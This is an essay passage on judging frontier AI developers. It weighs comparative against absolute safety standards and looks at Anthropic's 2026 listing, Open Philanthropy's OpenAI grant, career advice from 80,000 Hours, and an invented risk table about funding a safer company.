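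That estimate needs a baseline, as GovAI pointed out about companies' own risk assessments, and people can abuse the baseline in the same way. An engineer may reason that if she turns down a harmful job, somebody else will take it. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). A job offer suggests she would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful, and high salaries suggest the companies are short of talent. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

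### Credit for the least bad company

Critics disagree about whether to praise a company for being better than its rivals, and they mostly argue about Anthropic.

People who favour partial credit want companies to benefit from improving. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, said the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which requires someone to compare their safety records. Credit can also attract staff. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune (2024) suggested that a commitment to safety might increasingly help companies recruit scarce researchers.

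Opponents think the praise does harm. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic, which usually tops the scorecards, "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". A good reputation can persuade people who fear advanced AI to help build it, and can persuade legislators that somebody responsible is handling the problem. On this view, Leike's move is an example of the harm. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. One was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) covered a petition against the listing and critics who accused the company of retreating from its promises on regulation.

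Research on other industries suggests that the opponents have a point. The economists Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich found that, among American companies that had bribed foreign officials, those with better ratings for social responsibility got more lenient settlements from prosecutors, although good works in other areas don't make a bribe less serious. But ratings can also improve conduct. In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than others. Most of the difference came from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that could improve cheaply. If AI companies respond in the same way, a bad grade might get them to check that a hacking test is offline, but would do much less to make them solve alignment.

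Some critics judge companies both against an absolute standard and against each other. In 2023 the British government asked seven companies, including Anthropic, to set out their safety policies. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the answers in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He gave every company an F, but said some had earned a much higher F than others. The AI Safety Index similarly ranks Anthropic first but gives it a poor grade for existential safety.

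William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, gives credit for particular acts. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at "Critical", the highest risk level. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. He credits the company for that promise but still resigned, partly because the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers.

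His own standard is absolute. He thinks nobody should impose a significant risk on other people without overwhelming, independently reviewed evidence of a net benefit. If the estimated benefits are 1.1 times the costs, a small error could reverse the result, so he suggests a ratio of perhaps ten might be enough.

Critics can follow his example by praising a company's sacrifices and giving the absolute verdict in the same sentence. For example, a critic could write that Anthropic hasn't shown it can control the models it is working towards, but deserves credit for pausing the general release of new advanced models in November. An editor may cut the second half of such a sentence, so the failure should come first. Praise for "the responsible AI company" is riskier because it covers things the critic has never checked.

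### What shareholders can change

Investors have argued about partial credit for much longer. A best-in-class fund compares companies within each industry and buys those with the best ratings, so it may hold an oil company that pollutes less than other oil companies. A fund that uses exclusion usually applies an absolute standard, refusing to hold a whole industry or any company that fails a fixed requirement.

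Exclusion is supposed to make it more expensive for a company to raise money, because fewer people will buy its shares. In a 2001 model, Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner calculated that polluters would start to reform once roughly a fifth of investors shunned them. But in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that investors with more than 80% of all investable wealth would have to take part to change a company's cost of capital by more than 1%. When one fund refuses a share, another usually buys it for almost the same price. The boycott of apartheid South Africa mostly moved shares to investors who were indifferent to the cause, and a 1999 study by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that it had little effect on share prices.

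Exclusion can even make companies behave worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies pollute more when raising money costs them more, while clean companies hardly change when it gets cheaper. They suggest that a company short of money keeps using its existing dirty methods instead of investing in cleaner ones. A struggling AI developer might likewise cut safety research before it cuts work on its next product.

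Best-in-class investing gives a harmful company a reason to reform. Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier showed in a model that holding shares in a polluter that has taken a corrective step can reduce harm more than excluding every polluter, because a company gains nothing from the step if investors will exclude it anyway. But the investment also helps the company grow, and the strategy works less well if outsiders can't see whether the company has taken the step. The strategy therefore suits some AI safeguards better than others. An investor can check whether a developer has hired an outside auditor, but not whether its next model will be aligned.

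Davidson Heath and colleagues found that responsible investment funds in America picked companies that already behaved better, but found no evidence that the funds made them improve. Talking to managers has a somewhat better record. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li found that a large investor that pressed American companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters between 1999 and 2009 succeeded in 18% of its attempts.

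Anthropic's outside shareholders may do worse than that, because they have little say over who runs the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and that the founders effectively control the other three seats. Shareholders could help dissolve the trust, but only if all seven founders agreed. Law professor Ann Lipton, quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026), says that people either trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests or don't.

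Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests. But experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway in how it measures that good. An investor who wants an absolute test will therefore have to write one. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit conflicts with profit. At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that systems are safe. The pause in releases eleven days later was a good start, but it is too recent to show how shareholders will react to a long one.

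It also matters when someone invests. People who bought shares in the offering gave Anthropic about $81 billion, and a private sale brought in $26 billion more. Someone who buys a share on the stock market today pays its previous owner, not Anthropic, though a high share price makes it cheaper for the company to pay staff in shares or raise money later. The best time to withhold money was therefore before the listing. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley, one of the offering's banks, to postpone it, and on 10 November urged investors to be cautious. The offering went ahead nine days later and was the largest on record.

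Investors should also check what a rating measures. *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reported that researchers and investors were worried about Anthropic's ESG risks. Many ESG ratings estimate how much such risks could cost shareholders. A company can score well on such a rating if other people would bear most of the damage.

### A grant for a seat on the board

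Grant-makers can ask for influence in return for their money. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, a nonprofit at the time, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but its case for the grant depended on this partnership.

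Open Philanthropy's reasoning was mostly comparative. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It expected that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk, and it was right about OpenAI's importance.

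Open Philanthropy also published the questions it would ask later. It would check whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI, whether OpenAI was still a leader, and whether the two organisations still agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed a significant force for good or Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. These are sensible questions, but none specified a level of danger at which Open Philanthropy would withdraw. The second condition would have allowed it to renew the grant while OpenAI was still making the world less safe.

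Someone without personal ties to OpenAI might also have set a stricter test. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked there while advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, so readers could discount its judgement that OpenAI's leaders shared its values.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than thirty times the grant, so OpenAI would probably have found the money elsewhere. The board seat mattered more. Karnofsky left it in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the formal power to do this, but most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned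 within days, and Toner lost her seat. A funder that pays for influence should therefore ask whether that influence will last once the company has richer backers.

### Giving labour

People who work for a developer give it their labor, which is often scarcer than money. 80,000 Hours last substantially revised its guide to these jobs in August 2024, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs at these companies are among the best for reducing the risk of catastrophe, while others could be extremely harmful.

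Most jobs at a frontier AI company, including sales and fundraising, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid these jobs unless they "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good, which is close to an absolute test. It worries less about the employer when a job directly reduces risk. Protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful at any developer, but the value of a communications job depends heavily on which company it promotes. So the more a job's benefits depend on the company's success, the more certain an applicant should be that the company passes the absolute test.

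In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith chose to leave Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its model, Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He supports restraint in developing AI capabilities and takes the risk of existential catastrophe seriously, but he thought this job might be where he could do the most for safety.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which cites sources from 2026, tells people already at frontier companies that they have rare influence that may soon disappear, and encourages them to use it. The advice makes sense, but influence is also a convenient reason to stay. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though most will have much less. Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave when managers withhold important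 information from staff, or when nobody corrects bad decisions. Employees can judge such signs more honestly if they write them down before accepting the job and the shares.

80,000 Hours' largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who helped found it, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours discloses the main connections in a footnote. These ties are a good reason to also ask someone without them, though they don't make the advice wrong.

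### When backing the safer company raises the risk

In this invented example, two companies, Careful and Hasty, each run ten large AI projects a year. Each project has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster at Careful and a 0.3% chance at Hasty. Adding these chances gives a total risk of about 4% a year, with 1% from Careful and 3% from Hasty. A funder can pay for two more projects at Careful.

| What the grant does | Careful's projects | Hasty's projects | Total risk a year |
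|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 10 | 4.0% |
| Moves two projects from Hasty to Careful | 12 | 8 | 3.6% |
| Moves two, and both companies speed up by 5% | 12.6 | 8.4 | 3.8% |
| Moves two, and both companies speed up by 20% | 14.4 | 9.6 | 4.3% |
| Adds two at Careful, and Hasty carries on as before | 12 | 10 | 4.2% |

The grant makes the world safer if it takes work away from Hasty, for instance if the two companies compete for the same researchers and chips. But if it also makes both companies run more projects, the benefit shrinks, and it disappears once they speed up by 11% (4.0 ÷ 3.6 = 1.11). This speedup could happen if Hasty sees Careful's progress as a reason to hurry, or if it copies Careful's ideas. In the last row, neither company speeds up its other work, but the risk still rises because the grant pays for extra projects without replacing any. Two extra projects at Careful add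 0.2 percentage points, so Hasty has to drop at least two-thirds of a project to keep the grant from raising the total risk.

Careful is three times as safe as Hasty in every row, so the funder can't learn from a ranking of the companies which row applies. Shifting work from Hasty to Careful wouldn't make the industry safe either. Even if Careful ran all twenty projects, the risk would be 2% a year, 200 times the American benchmark for damage to a reactor's core. The funder should also compare the grant with other uses of the money. If the same sum paid for a safeguard that both companies adopted and that made every project 15% less risky, the total risk would fall to 3.4%, lower than in any row of the table.

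The table may exaggerate the harm from speed, because faster companies might only bring forward projects that they would have run anyway. The main harm would then be that everyone has less time to make the later projects safe. 80,000 Hours also mentions an argument that slowing down now could be dangerous, because computing power would keep accumulating and allow a sudden jump later. But the table is based on the assumption that hurrying doesn't make each project riskier, and it probably does.

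Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was for years the main funder of Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna, has faced this problem with his own money. He gave to OpenAI early on, fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial, and then became one of the first investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article, which reports that the couple invested "to promote safety, not racing". Moskovitz now says that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from selling it. That removes a personal motive, but it doesn't undo any acceleration their original investment caused.

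### A procedure for critics and funders

1. State the decision, including whether you could turn down every developer and what would probably happen if you did.
2. Apply the absolute test. Set the requirement before looking at any scores, and enter "not shown" where the evidence is missing.
3. Rank the developers that pass. If none does, anyone free to walk away should stop here. Someone who has to choose can rank the failures, but should call them failures.
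4. Say what would change the verdict, and by when.
5. Publish both results together, along with any ties to the companies.

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant for a developer's general work. The foundation requires proof that the developer can switch off every copy of a model within an hour, and an outside audit whose findings the developer can't edit. On the public evidence, no frontier developer has provided both, so the foundation keeps its money or spends it on something else, such as training auditors. It could then announce that no developer met its requirements, that Anthropic leads on the published scorecards, and that it will reconsider when a developer passes an unannounced shutdown drill and publishes a full audit.
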